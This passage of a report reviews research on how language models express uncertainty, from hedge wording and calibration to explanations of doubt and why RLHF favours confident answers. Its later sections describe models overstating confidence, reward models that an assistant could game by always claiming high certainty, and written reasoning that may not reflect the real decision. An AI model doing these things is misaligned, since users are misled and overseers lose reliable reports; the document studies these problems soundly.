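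In *CAPphrase*, Kucharski has since collected ratings of 19 phrases from more than 5,000 people in an online quiz. Participants also judged which of two phrases conveys the higher probability. These comparisons are useful to developers because two phrases that people can't reliably rank shouldn't stand for different levels of confidence.

Another way is to pool older studies, as Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. They converted results from several experiments to a common scale and obtained values for 115 phrases, each based on an average of 336 ratings. When an answer contains several hedges, they average the values, because earlier research found that listeners do roughly the same. "I think" has a value of 0.63 and "very likely" 0.85, so "I think it's very likely" gets 0.74.

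A table like this shows how an average reader interprets the words. Tian and colleagues instead fitted the values for GPT-4 to how often the model's answers were right. The difference matters for the results below.

### Do models read hedges as people do?

Researchers often have a language model estimate how confident a sentence sounds, so it matters whether models and people agree. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people in the United States sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable the speaker thought the statement was, in steps of five points. The readers couldn't know whether the statements were true, so they had to judge from the uncertainty phrase alone. Ten models then did the same task.

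The main score is the share of human ratings that an answer matches exactly. The highest possible score from assigning one number to each of the 14 phrases is 27.6%, which comes from always choosing the most popular number. The average person scored 17.6%, GPT-4 24.4% and Gemini 25.4%. Seven of the ten models were significantly closer to the consensus than the average person. The models' answers varied much less than people's, though, so they can be used to predict fairly well how a typical reader will interpret a phrase, but they are a poor guide to how much readers differ.

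Belem and colleagues then used plainly true or false statements made from easy trivia questions. Ratings of the speaker's confidence should depend only on the uncertainty phrase, but the six best models rated it 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. The gap reached 49.5 points for "possible" but was about 6 for "uncertain". People showed a much smaller gap. On 400 further science statements, nine of the ten models had the same bias, with gaps of 6 to 17 points.

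This bias can distort summaries. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought something "probable". ChatGPT used "conclude" in the headline about human-caused climate change, but "suggests" and "possible" in the one about a link between vaccines and autism. Neither headline reflects the word in the passage, though many of us would prefer the vaccine headline to a more confident one. The bias could also affect faithfulness scores, because a model judging decisiveness may score a hedge as more doubtful than a person would if it recognizes the answer as false.

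The newest of these models, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. The direction of the bias is still worth checking in any newer model used as a judge.

### A cheaper way to score hedges

Models use many hedges that a list of 18 phrases doesn't include. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write answers at five levels of confidence. They sampled 10,000 of these answers and had five online workers rate each from 0 to 100.

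They then discarded most of the 50,000 ratings. They first identified workers who reliably gave 0 to outright refusals, and calculated the mean and standard deviation of those workers' ratings at each level. They kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the mean, which left 12,762. The final test set contains the 1,622 answers that still had at least three ratings. Of these, 988 are at the moderate level and only 64 at the high level.

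Careless workers probably gave some of the discarded ratings. But if ratings follow a bell curve, about a third of careful ratings will also lie more than one standard deviation from the mean. The filter therefore removes both mistakes and genuine differences between readers, so the test set measures how well a method predicts the consensus rather than a particular reader's reaction.

Tao and colleagues trained a small language model, which they call a mapper, to predict the ratings from the text. Its mean squared error was 51, which means it was typically off by about 7 points. GPT-5 was typically off by about 14 points when asked directly for a score and 17 with the prompt for decisiveness. The mapper had an advantage because its training ratings had passed through the same filter. It also runs on a local machine in about a second, while GPT-5 took more than ten minutes to score a whole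 benchmark.

With the mapper, Tao and colleagues could compare hedges with other confidence signals. These are their results for GPT-5 mini on three sets of factual questions, with the ECE (lower is better) before the AUROC (higher is better):

| Signal | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges, ordinary prompt | 0.48 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.54 | 0.29 / 0.57 |
| Hedges, on request | 0.34 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.60 | 0.23 / 0.67 |
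| Written number | 0.29 / 0.81 | 0.32 / 0.74 | 0.33 / 0.79 |
| Semantic uncertainty, from repeated samples | 0.26 / 0.73 | 0.13 / 0.71 | 0.11 / 0.81 |

Requesting hedges improved both scores on all three sets. On NQ-Open and PopQA, the requested hedges matched the model's accuracy more closely than its written numbers did. They were clearly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the numbers would be more useful to a reader deciding which answers to check. On SimpleQA, the two were level on AUROC, although refusals may have helped, because Tao and colleagues counted them as zero confidence.

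### When "very likely" goes with wrong answers

A model can interpret a phrase as people do and still use it for answers that don't warrant that level of confidence. Duan and colleagues first scored models' hedges using their table of the values people give such phrases. In seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, the scores predicted right answers better than chance. But for GPT-4o on a set of school math problems, the AUROC was 0.41, meaning that the answers that sounded more confident were more often wrong.

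They then fitted new values for each model. Their method, VOCAL, averages the values of the hedges in an answer and adjusts them until the averages are high for right answers and low for wrong ones. This raised GPT-4o's AUROC on the mathematics problems to about 0.6. Some of the values for GPT-4o on science questions are far from the human ones:

| Phrase | Human rating | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
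|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Confident | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Duan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's use of these phrases isn't aligned with people's. But the fitted values in the right-hand column show which phrases went with right answers, not how GPT-4o interprets a phrase such as "very likely". In Belem and colleagues' test, its average interpretations were within 6 points of people's. Some of the fitted values also look unreliable. A value of exactly 0 for "likely" would mean that such answers were never right, and may well come from a handful of cases. The method also pulls the values of similar phrases together, and by default it measures similarity by shared three-unit sequences. If the units are letters, "likely" and "unlikely" count as similar.

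The models are also old, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to DeepSeek-V3.1 (released in 2025), and none is among today's leading models. The individual values are therefore of little use for a current chatbot, but a developer can repeat the procedure with a few hundred graded answers.

### Treating a phrase as a spread of probabilities

All these tables give each phrase one number. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each phrase a distribution, because one person may use "high confidence" for anything from 80% to 100%, and different people may use it for different ranges.

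Their example for "maybe" is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2, a symmetrical hump centred on 50%. Its density at probability s is 6s(1 − s), and it spreads the word over the scale as follows:

| Probability | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "maybe" | 10% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 10% |

To compute the calibration error, one splits each answer marked "maybe" across five bins instead of putting it all in the 50% bin. The 50% bin gets 0.30 of the answer, each neighbouring bin gets 0.25 and each outer bin gets 0.10. The score then reflects how vague the word is and depends less on where the bins begin and end.

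Wang and colleagues tried this on radiologists, using distributions from a survey of how radiologists understand such phrases. They compared 2,662 chest X-ray reports with CT scans of the same patients, which show more detail. Calibration varied a good deal between radiologists and between diseases. The scans tended to confirm low-confidence findings more often than the reports' wording implied, and high-confidence findings less often.

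A developer can't lower "likely" by 5 points as they could a number, so the method involves changing words instead. For example, the developer might replace "likely" with "maybe" in 30% of cases. This would correct the average, but it wouldn't identify which "likely" answers should get the weaker word. Wang and colleagues therefore choose settings that mostly either replace a phrase every time or leave it unchanged.

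### From 0.7 to a word and back

To express the 0.7 confidence from the beginning of this section, the chatbot writes "likely", the IPCC phrase with the closest median reading (67%). "Very likely" has a median reading of 86%, so it would overstate the model's confidence to most readers.

We can use the scoring from the earlier comparison of flat answers, abstention and hedges, in which the reader gains 1 point for acting on a right answer and loses 2 for acting on a wrong one. She should then act if she thinks the answer is more than two thirds likely to be right. At the true probability of 70%, acting gains her 0.10 points on average.

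| Reader | Reading of "likely" | Expected gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Kent's table | 75% | +0.25 | Acts |
| Median reader in the IPCC test | 67% | +0.01 | Acts, just |
| Average in the pooled ratings | 65.5% | −0.04 | Doesn't act |
| 9 points above the IPCC median | 76% | +0.28 | Acts |
| 9 points below the IPCC median | 58% | −0.26 | Doesn't act |

The last two rows are illustrations based on Belem and colleagues' experiment, in which one person's readings differed from the group's by an average of 9 points. The same word from the same well-calibrated model leads some readers to act and others to hold back, and better calibration can't fix that. Writing "likely (about 70%)" would probably bring readers' interpretations closer together. In the IPCC test, when a range accompanied the word "likely", the gap between the lowest and highest values a person considered possible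 shrank from 30 points to 23.

### Number, phrase or both

| | Number ("70%") | Phrase ("likely") | Phrase with number ("likely, about 70%") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | High | Low | High, or as wide as the range given |
| Ease of reading | Harder for people who dislike percentages | Reads naturally | Longer, but suits both kinds of reader |
| False precision | A serious risk | A small risk | A risk that a range reduces |
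| Differences between readers and languages | Smallest | Largest | Smaller than for the phrase alone |

The main argument against numbers is false precision. Readers may take an exact figure as a sign of expertise, whether or not the evidence supports it. Agreement among only ten samples is too rough an estimate to report as a single figure without a range. If the 70% comes from 400 graded answers of the same kind, of which 280 were right, the range is about 65% to 75%, and "about 70%" is fair. Budescu and colleagues recommend making the message as precise as the evidence, and in their work narrower ranges led people to give narrower estimates.

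Phrases work best for casual questions and for long replies, where a percentage after every sentence would be tiresome. For a claim that someone may act on, I would use both a phrase and a percentage. The percentage matters most across languages, because a developer can't assume that a translated hedge conveys the same probability. Belem and colleagues suggest that "probable" and "very likely" may differ in meaning between English and Chinese. Tests on users are needed to find out whether labels and percentages in a chatbot's interface change what users believe.

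A number doesn't help if the reader can't tell what it refers to. If a chatbot is 70% sure that taking ibuprofen with sertraline raises the risk of bleeding, but writes "There is a 70% chance of bleeding with ibuprofen and sertraline", readers could think that seven in ten patients will bleed. Belem and colleagues cite research showing that people take "I am almost certain" to be about the speaker's knowledge and "it is almost certain" to be about chance in the world. The chatbot should therefore present the figure as its confidence in a specific claim: "I'm about 70% sure that taking these together raises your risk of stomach bleeding."

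## Saying why the model is unsure

If the chatbot says "I'm about 70% sure that taking these together raises your risk of stomach bleeding", the woman learns how confident it is, but not how she could find out more. That depends on why it is unsure, and the figure could be 70% for any of several reasons. If the model learned little about the two drugs, she needs a pharmacist. If she wrote only "my antidepressant", she can remove the doubt herself by naming the drug. If the chatbot found two web pages that disagree, she can look at who published them.

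### Five reasons for doubt

A sentence about the cause of the doubt can point the user to a suitable next step.

| Reason | Question | Useful sentence | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Does ibuprofen interact with this new drug? | "I have no reliable information on this drug, so I'm guessing from similar ones." | Ask a pharmacist, or paste in the leaflet |
| Ambiguous question | Can I take ibuprofen with my antidepressant? | "That depends on the antidepressant. Which one do you take?" | Name the drug |
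| Several right answers | Who judged this talent show? | "There were three judges, and I'm sure of all of them." | Use any of the names |
| Conflicting sources | Is ibuprofen safe with sertraline? | "A forum post calls it safe, but the medicines regulator warns of bleeding." | Open both and compare them |
| Contested interpretation | Do this patient's visits suggest abuse at home? | "There is more than one reasonable reading. More time for her own account may help." | Talk to the patient and to colleagues |

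Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limits, and more training data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or from details missing in the input, and improving the model would not remove it. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that this division fails in conversation. A model can't learn from training which antidepressant a stranger takes, so its uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the model could remove that uncertainty by asking the person, so it also looks epistemic.

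The definitions conflict even without a conversation. Suppose a model has narrowed the possibilities to two, that an event always happens or that it never does. Its epistemic uncertainty is close to zero if the measure is how many possibilities remain, but at its maximum if the measure is how much they differ. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so methods meant to separate them put cases in much the same order for both.

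Kirchhof and colleagues propose that a chatbot should first ask for missing details. If doubt remains, it should state which answers are still possible, why it can't choose between them and what information would help. But too many questions drive the user away, and she may not know the answers. A chatbot that never asks has to cover every case at length or assume the missing details without saying so. Kirchhof and colleagues suggest choosing questions by how much the answer would reduce the uncertainty.

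Real questions are often ambiguous. One study found that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions were ambiguous. The release date of the first Harry Potter film, for example, depends on the country. In another study, GPT-3.5 distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models may do better.

### Questions with several right answers

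The first season of *Britain's Got Talent* had three judges: Simon Cowell, Piers Morgan and Amanda Holden. Suppose a model knows all three and picks one at random each time someone asks it to name a judge. Each name appears a third of the time, so self-consistency is 0.33 and semantic entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. That entropy is higher than the 1.16 bits in the earlier bleeding example, although every answer here is right. The contradiction count that Yona and colleagues use doesn't treat these different answers as uncertainty, because naming Morgan as a judge doesn't contradict naming Cowell.

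Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024), in *MAQA*, tested confidence signals on 2,042 questions that each have several right answers: 642 about world knowledge, 400 in mathematics and 1,000 requiring common sense. They asked for all the answers at once and scored each list by the share of its entries that were right. For comparison, they used similar questions with one right answer. These are the average AUROCs:

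| Signal | Knowledge, one answer | Knowledge, several answers | All tasks, one answer | All tasks, several answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Written confidence | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Agreement among five replies | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The entropy row averages six open models, while the other two rows average a partly different set of five, so only comparisons within a row or between the last two rows are fair. Entropy's score fell the most because, on knowledge questions, the model gave less probability to any one right answer when there were more of them. Its token probabilities therefore indicated less certainty even when it could answer correctly. Agreement held up because Yang and colleagues compared whole lists. A model that can identify all three judges will name the same three each time, perhaps in a different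 order. By asking for the complete list before measuring agreement, a developer can therefore distinguish a question with several right answers from one the model can't answer.

For Llama 3-8B, the AUROC of entropy fell from 0.81 to 0.70 when knowledge questions had several answers, but only from 0.79 to 0.76 when the questions were ambiguous. Yang and colleagues explain that models usually pick one interpretation of an ambiguous question and answer that. A model can therefore look sure because it has picked an interpretation the user didn't intend. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the problem doesn't depend on their age, since no confidence score for an answer can show that it answers the wrong question.

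### The case for and against a single number

Most tests of a model's confidence cover only uncertainty from missing knowledge. In *From Calibration to Collaboration*, Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 methods for estimating uncertainty and the 22 benchmarks used in at least two of the papers on those methods. Only one benchmark, a set of ambiguous questions, deliberately included aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that more knowledge would not remove. The others generally assume one correct answer, so a perfect model would be certain every time.

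Real decisions often lack such an answer. Devic and colleagues recommend testing on data such as FolkTexts, in which models predict facts about people from US census records. Suppose 70 of 100 people with the same recorded age, job and schooling earn more than a certain amount. The best answer for any one of them is 70%, and a model that gave 99% would be wrong even if that person did earn more. In such cases the user needs a probability, with a sentence explaining that the records aren't enough to be certain.

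Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, argue that some professional questions don't suit probabilities. They accept that a doctor can use a 70% chance of bacterial infection, but contrast this with a patient who visits often with vague, changing complaints, which might indicate abuse at home. The doctor has to decide whether to ask directly, what to write in the records and how to keep the patient safe. These choices depend on values and circumstances, and doctors may reasonably interpret the same visits differently. Delacroix and colleagues fear that an assistant that reports only measurable doubts would draw attention away from doubts that can't be measured, and that doctors would gradually lose the skill of noticing them.

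They suggest that a system reviewing a student's essay could mark which comments concern contested cultural interpretation and which concern grammar. Teachers, doctors and other professionals would decide together how systems express such doubts, and would revise the wording as their standards change.

The paper proposes this but doesn't test it on users. Contested cases also contain questions of fact, such as how often similar visits turn out to involve abuse. An estimate would help the doctor decide how urgently to make time for the patient, but not how to raise the subject. It makes sense to give probabilities for the factual parts and describe the competing readings of the rest.

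Numbers are also easy to check against graded answers, whereas there is no similarly simple test for "the sources disagree". Software can act on a number, too. A hospital's program could send every answer below 80% confidence to a pharmacist, but it would first have to interpret a paragraph about conflicting sources. Kirchhof and colleagues accept the point about software and recommend numbers when another automated system will use the output.

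Devic and colleagues consider the objection that existing benchmarks allow fast progress, while studies with people are slow and expensive. They reply that deploying a poorly tested tool costs more, and cite a sepsis warning system from the health software company Epic. It performed badly in hospitals, and staff trusted it so little that they tried to keep it out of their decisions. This is a good argument for testing with users, but it doesn't show that written reasons would have worked better than scores.

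### Explaining doubt in fact-checking

Fact-checking is a natural place to try written reasons, because the evidence often conflicts. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, developed a method called CLUE for models whose internals are accessible. It works in three steps:

1. The model reads a claim and two pieces of evidence, and assigns probabilities to "supports", "refutes" and "neutral". The entropy of these probabilities measures its uncertainty.
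2. CLUE uses the model's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others, to find pairs of phrases that matter to the verdict. A second model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
3. The first model receives the three most important pairs and writes how they affect its certainty.

Sun and colleagues inserted random words into the input to check whether the explanations matched the model's uncertainty. If a word changes the entropy a lot, a faithful explanation should be more likely to mention it. When they simply prompted three models to explain their uncertainty, the correlation was negative in all six tests (−0.03 to −0.13), meaning the models mentioned influential words slightly less often than unimportant ones. CLUE made the correlations positive, but the highest was only 0.10.

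Twelve people then ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from the plain prompt and two from versions of CLUE. A CLUE explanation came first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time. Both figures are only slightly above chance, because two of the three explanations came from CLUE and random ranking would put one of them first about 67% of the time.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations of uncertainty with a number alone in a larger experiment. The 208 participants, native English speakers recruited online, each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites, with up to five minutes per claim. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a verdict on each claim. Half the verdicts were wrong, and the model's certainty was high for half the claims and low for the rest. Participants could click to read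 two evidence documents, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

One group saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage. A second also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of the uncertainty, produced with CLUE and lightly edited. The two kinds of explanation were equally long, which matters because length alone can raise trust.

| | Verdict and number only | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
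|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 69 | 69 | 70 |
| Helpfulness rating (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.88 | 3.80 |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened every evidence document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

People found the explanations of uncertainty more helpful than a verdict with a number, but no more helpful than ordinary explanations of the verdict. The type of explanation also didn't significantly affect whether they used the verdict or how much they trusted the system. Participants seem to have read both kinds of explanation in place of some of the evidence. The study may have missed a benefit because participants in every group could easily check the verdict against the documents.

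The explanations may also have been poor. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating the energy invested in building it. The system judged this false with 31% certainty. One reason it gave for its uncertainty was that "expended to" in the evidence matched "invested in building" in the claim, which gives a reader nothing to investigate. The explanation of the verdict was more useful. According to it, the claim came from a shortened quotation, and in the full text a badly placed windmill may never repay the energy, but a well-placed one could do so within three years. A good explanation of the doubt would have been that the claim may be true of a badly placed windmill but not of a well-placed one.

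### What written reasoning adds

The steps that reasoning models write out before answering seem to improve the confidence they state. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, mostly at 32 billion parameters, on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. (The published results for two of them, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical throughout, so the count may include one set of results twice.)

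Greater accuracy doesn't explain the whole improvement. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was right less often than the ordinary version (57% vs. 64%), but its calibration error was lower (0.21 vs. 0.25) and its AUROC was higher (0.72 vs. 0.64).

To find out which part of the reasoning helped, Yoon and colleagues removed different parts from the text written by one model and had it state its confidence again. These are the results on TriviaQA:

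| Reasoning text | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the discussion of its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Considering other answers mattered most, and reflecting explicitly on confidence added little. Without hedges, the model almost always stated either 95% or 65%. This made it overconfident, but the two values separated right answers from wrong ones well. Simply making the model reason for longer did not reliably improve calibration. Putting three examples of such reasoning in the prompt also helped ordinary models, cutting GLM-4's calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.150 to 0.029.

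All these questions had answers, and Yoon and colleagues deliberately used a version of one dataset without ambiguous questions. Reasoning can do harm on questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models contain information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

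The two findings are compatible. Considering alternatives helps a model judge which of several candidate answers is right, but it can also lead the model to settle on one when it should ask what the user meant. A developer who tests only on questions with known answers would see only the improvement. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models need testing on both these questions and ambiguous ones.

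The reasoning text may also give the wrong reason for the doubt. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision. The negative correlations in the CLUE experiments are an example. Kumaran and colleagues' work on Gemma suggests how this could happen. The model's confidence rating drew partly on an evaluation it had stored before anyone asked for a rating, and a reason it writes afterwards might have no connection to that evaluation. In September 2026, OpenAI also said that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

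Explanations of doubt are therefore most dependable when users can check them. If a chatbot reports that a forum post and a regulator disagree about ibuprofen, the woman can open both pages. The disagreement is worth knowing about even if something else lowered the model's confidence. An explanation such as "I'm unsure because my training data on this was limited" is much harder to check, and a model might produce it as a stock phrase.

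### Long answers and agents

A long answer can contain one doubtful claim among many safe ones, and an overall confidence figure doesn't show which one it is. Suppose two answers each make ten independent claims. In the first, every claim has a 95% chance of being right. In the second, nine have a 99% chance and one has a 66% chance. The chance that the whole answer is right is about 60% in both cases, and the average confidence per claim is nearly the same (95% and 96%). But if a reader of the second answer knows which claim is doubtful, she can remove most of the risk by checking it.

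The hedge should therefore go next to the doubtful claim: "Sertraline is an SSRI. I'm less sure of the maximum dose below, so check it on the leaflet." To do this, the developer needs a separate confidence estimate for each claim, and token probabilities can be misleading estimates. On the reasoning tasks in MAQA, models assigned higher probabilities to later entries in a list than to the first, which made wrong entries harder to detect. Models can be trained to express such doubts in long answers, but this requires methods designed for long answers.

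Agents are models that use tools such as search engines and carry out tasks over many steps. They add another source of doubt, because they may not have completed every check. Suppose one agent searches a drug database and passes "no interactions found" to another agent, which writes the reply. The search may have covered both drugs and found nothing, or the database may not have listed one of them. The message doesn't show which happened, so the second agent may write "these drugs don't interact". Delacroix and colleagues warn that poorly expressed uncertainty compounds in this way as agents pass results to one another.

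A confidence score alone wouldn't prevent this mistake, since the first agent could attach 90% to its message in either case. The agent should also pass on what it searched and what it couldn't find: "The database has no entry for sertraline, so I haven't checked for interactions." Software can still use the score to decide whether a person should review the reply, and the reviewer can see from the sentence what to look up.

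The same applies to a coding agent. "The fix should work" is less useful than "All 40 unit tests pass, but I didn't run the payment tests because I couldn't reach the test server." With the second report, the programmer knows which tests she still has to run. She can also check the agent's command log to see whether the 40 tests ran and passed.

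## Why assistants sound surer than they should

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models, in published rules, to admit doubt. Their chatbots still tend to sound too sure, partly because confident answers earn higher human ratings and test scores.

### What the developers' rules ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Its rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, change what the user does. The model should hedge more clearly the less sure it is and the more harm a mistake could do. The rule applies to the question about ibuprofen and sertraline because doubt could lead the woman to ask a pharmacist, and a bleed could be serious.

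The Spec also ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, both chatbots did worse than one that declined to answer, and the flat reply was the worst outcome.

The ranking alone doesn't settle when a model should hedge, because that depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Here are two made-up sets of points that both respect it:

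| Outcome | Harsh on confident errors | Mild on confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 2 | 2 |
| Hedged right answer | 1 | 1 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −1 | −1 |
| Confident wrong answer | −4 | −2 |

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A hedged answer earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points in both columns. A confident answer earns an average of 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4 points in the harsh column and 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 in the mild one, so hedging is better only with the harsh points. With those points, hedging is best whenever the chance of being right is between 50% and 75%. With the mild points, hedging is never best, because a confident answer earns more above 50% and silence earns more below it. A developer could therefore turn the ranking into a training reward and still teach a model never to hedge.

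By default, OpenAI wants models to use conversational hedges and no percentages. For a best guess with a decent chance of being wrong, it suggests "I think", "I believe" or "It might be". People interpret these phrases so differently that the phrases give only a rough idea of the odds. In the Spec, OpenAI also asks for a short disclaimer or a recommendation to see a professional on medical, legal and financial questions. A model that follows this rule may send the woman to a pharmacist however sure it is, so the advice tells her little about its confidence. An August 2026 update to the Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

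In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic wants Claude's uncertainty to be calibrated to the evidence, which concerns accuracy. It also wants Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, which is faithful uncertainty. These aims conflict when a model repeats the same mistake every time, because the model may be confident in the wrong answer.

Models don't always follow their developers' written rules. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the Spec a target and says its models don't yet follow it perfectly. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering the text-related parts of the Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, also graded all the replies, including its own. The prompts cover 225 requirements,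 an average of fewer than three prompts each, so the overall rates show little about hedging. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

### How nine models hedged in 2023

*Relying on the Unreliable* measured how often language models use phrases that express certainty or doubt. The researchers put 284 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects to nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models, using 49 prompts. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers contained any such phrase. The share rose to 16% when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to 65% when they asked the model to indicate its certainty.

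Across all the prompts, 20% of answers expressed certainty ("I'm certain") and 14% expressed doubt. Six of the nine models expressed certainty significantly more often than doubt. Answers that expressed certainty were wrong 47% of the time. The phrases still carried some information, since answers that expressed doubt were wrong 68% of the time. Random guessing would have been wrong 75% of the time.

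Newer models have since replaced all nine, and more recent tests suggest that the pattern has weakened but not disappeared. In the March 2025 news test described at the beginning, ChatGPT rarely hedged, although most of its answers were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, was right about 83% of the time when it stated a confidence of 90 or more. That is still well below its stated confidence, but much better than 53%, though the questions were different.

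### What people make of a missing hedge

*Relying on the Unreliable* found that people treated a reply without a hedge as a confident one. In the study, 25 people in the United States played a game with an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. Each person saw 106 questions about the capitals of little-known countries, with only the beginning of Marvin's reply to each, such as "I think it's...". For each question, they chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later.

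The players relied on nearly 90% of the replies that expressed certainty and looked up the answer for about 90% of those that expressed doubt. They also relied on nearly 90% of plain replies, such as "The answer is...". This makes the 5% figure more worrying, because people would probably read most of the other 95% of answers as confident.

In an interactive version, new groups of 25 people played 50 rounds each. They saw Marvin's whole answer and found out after each round whether they had decided well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. When the wording always matched the truth, people made the right choice 97% of the time.

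Another group saw five wrong answers that expressed certainty during the first 20 rounds. Someone who followed the wording would have chosen correctly in 15 of these rounds, or 75%, and the group averaged 76%. In the other 30 rounds, the wording was always reliable, but the group chose correctly only 86% of the time. Every doubtful answer was wrong, yet the group also relied on 9% of them, compared with 3% when the wording was reliable throughout. A few confident errors therefore seem to have made people worse at using both confident and doubtful phrases.

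The setting was artificial because the researchers chose capitals that players were unlikely to know, so players had almost nothing but the wording to go on. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of players, which probably makes people look better at using the phrases than they are.

### How human feedback discourages hedges

Developers turn a base model into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

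1. People compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices and gives each reply a score.
3. The developer trains the assistant to write replies that get high scores.

*Relying on the Unreliable* found signs that raters are biased against expressions of doubt. In four datasets used to train a public reward model, phrases of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so raters didn't favor emphatic certainty either. In direct comparisons, they preferred plain statements to both. The counts don't show why raters rejected hedged texts more often, and some of those texts may have been worse answers.

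The bias was much clearer in the reward model. On questions about capitals, plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty 0.82 and openings that expressed doubt −1.86. Reward models usually turn scores into preferences with this formula:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The reward model scores plain openings 5.89 points higher than doubtful ones, which corresponds to a chance above 99% that a rater would prefer the plain opening. The raters' actual preference was far weaker, so the reward model may have exaggerated it. However, the size of the gap may be misleading because the raters compared full texts rather than short openings.

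Base models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the versions trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often. A GPT-3 version trained only on example replies still expressed doubt more often, which suggests that RLHF caused the switch.

The same problem can affect confidence scores. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* summarizes work by Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often favour highly confident replies whether or not they are correct. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 points to any reply that ends "Confidence: 9 out of 10". The assistant then gets the highest reward by ending every reply that way, whether its answer has a 90% chance of being right or a 20% chance.

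If the reward instead depended on whether the answer was right, with the ending gaining 0.3 points on a right answer and losing 1 point on a wrong one, the ending would raise the expected reward only when the chance p of being right was above about 77%, the point at which 0.3p exceeds 1 − p. To give such a reward, the developer needs to know which answers are right, and a rater's preference doesn't always show this.

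Training on preferences may also raise a model's internal confidence. Xiao and colleagues (2025), whose work the same paper summarizes, describe a "preference collapse", in which a model trained towards preferred replies puts more of its probability on a single answer and neglects alternatives that could be right. Even a hedge that matched the model's internal confidence would then understate the doubt, because training has distorted that confidence.

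### Why models trust answers in their own turn

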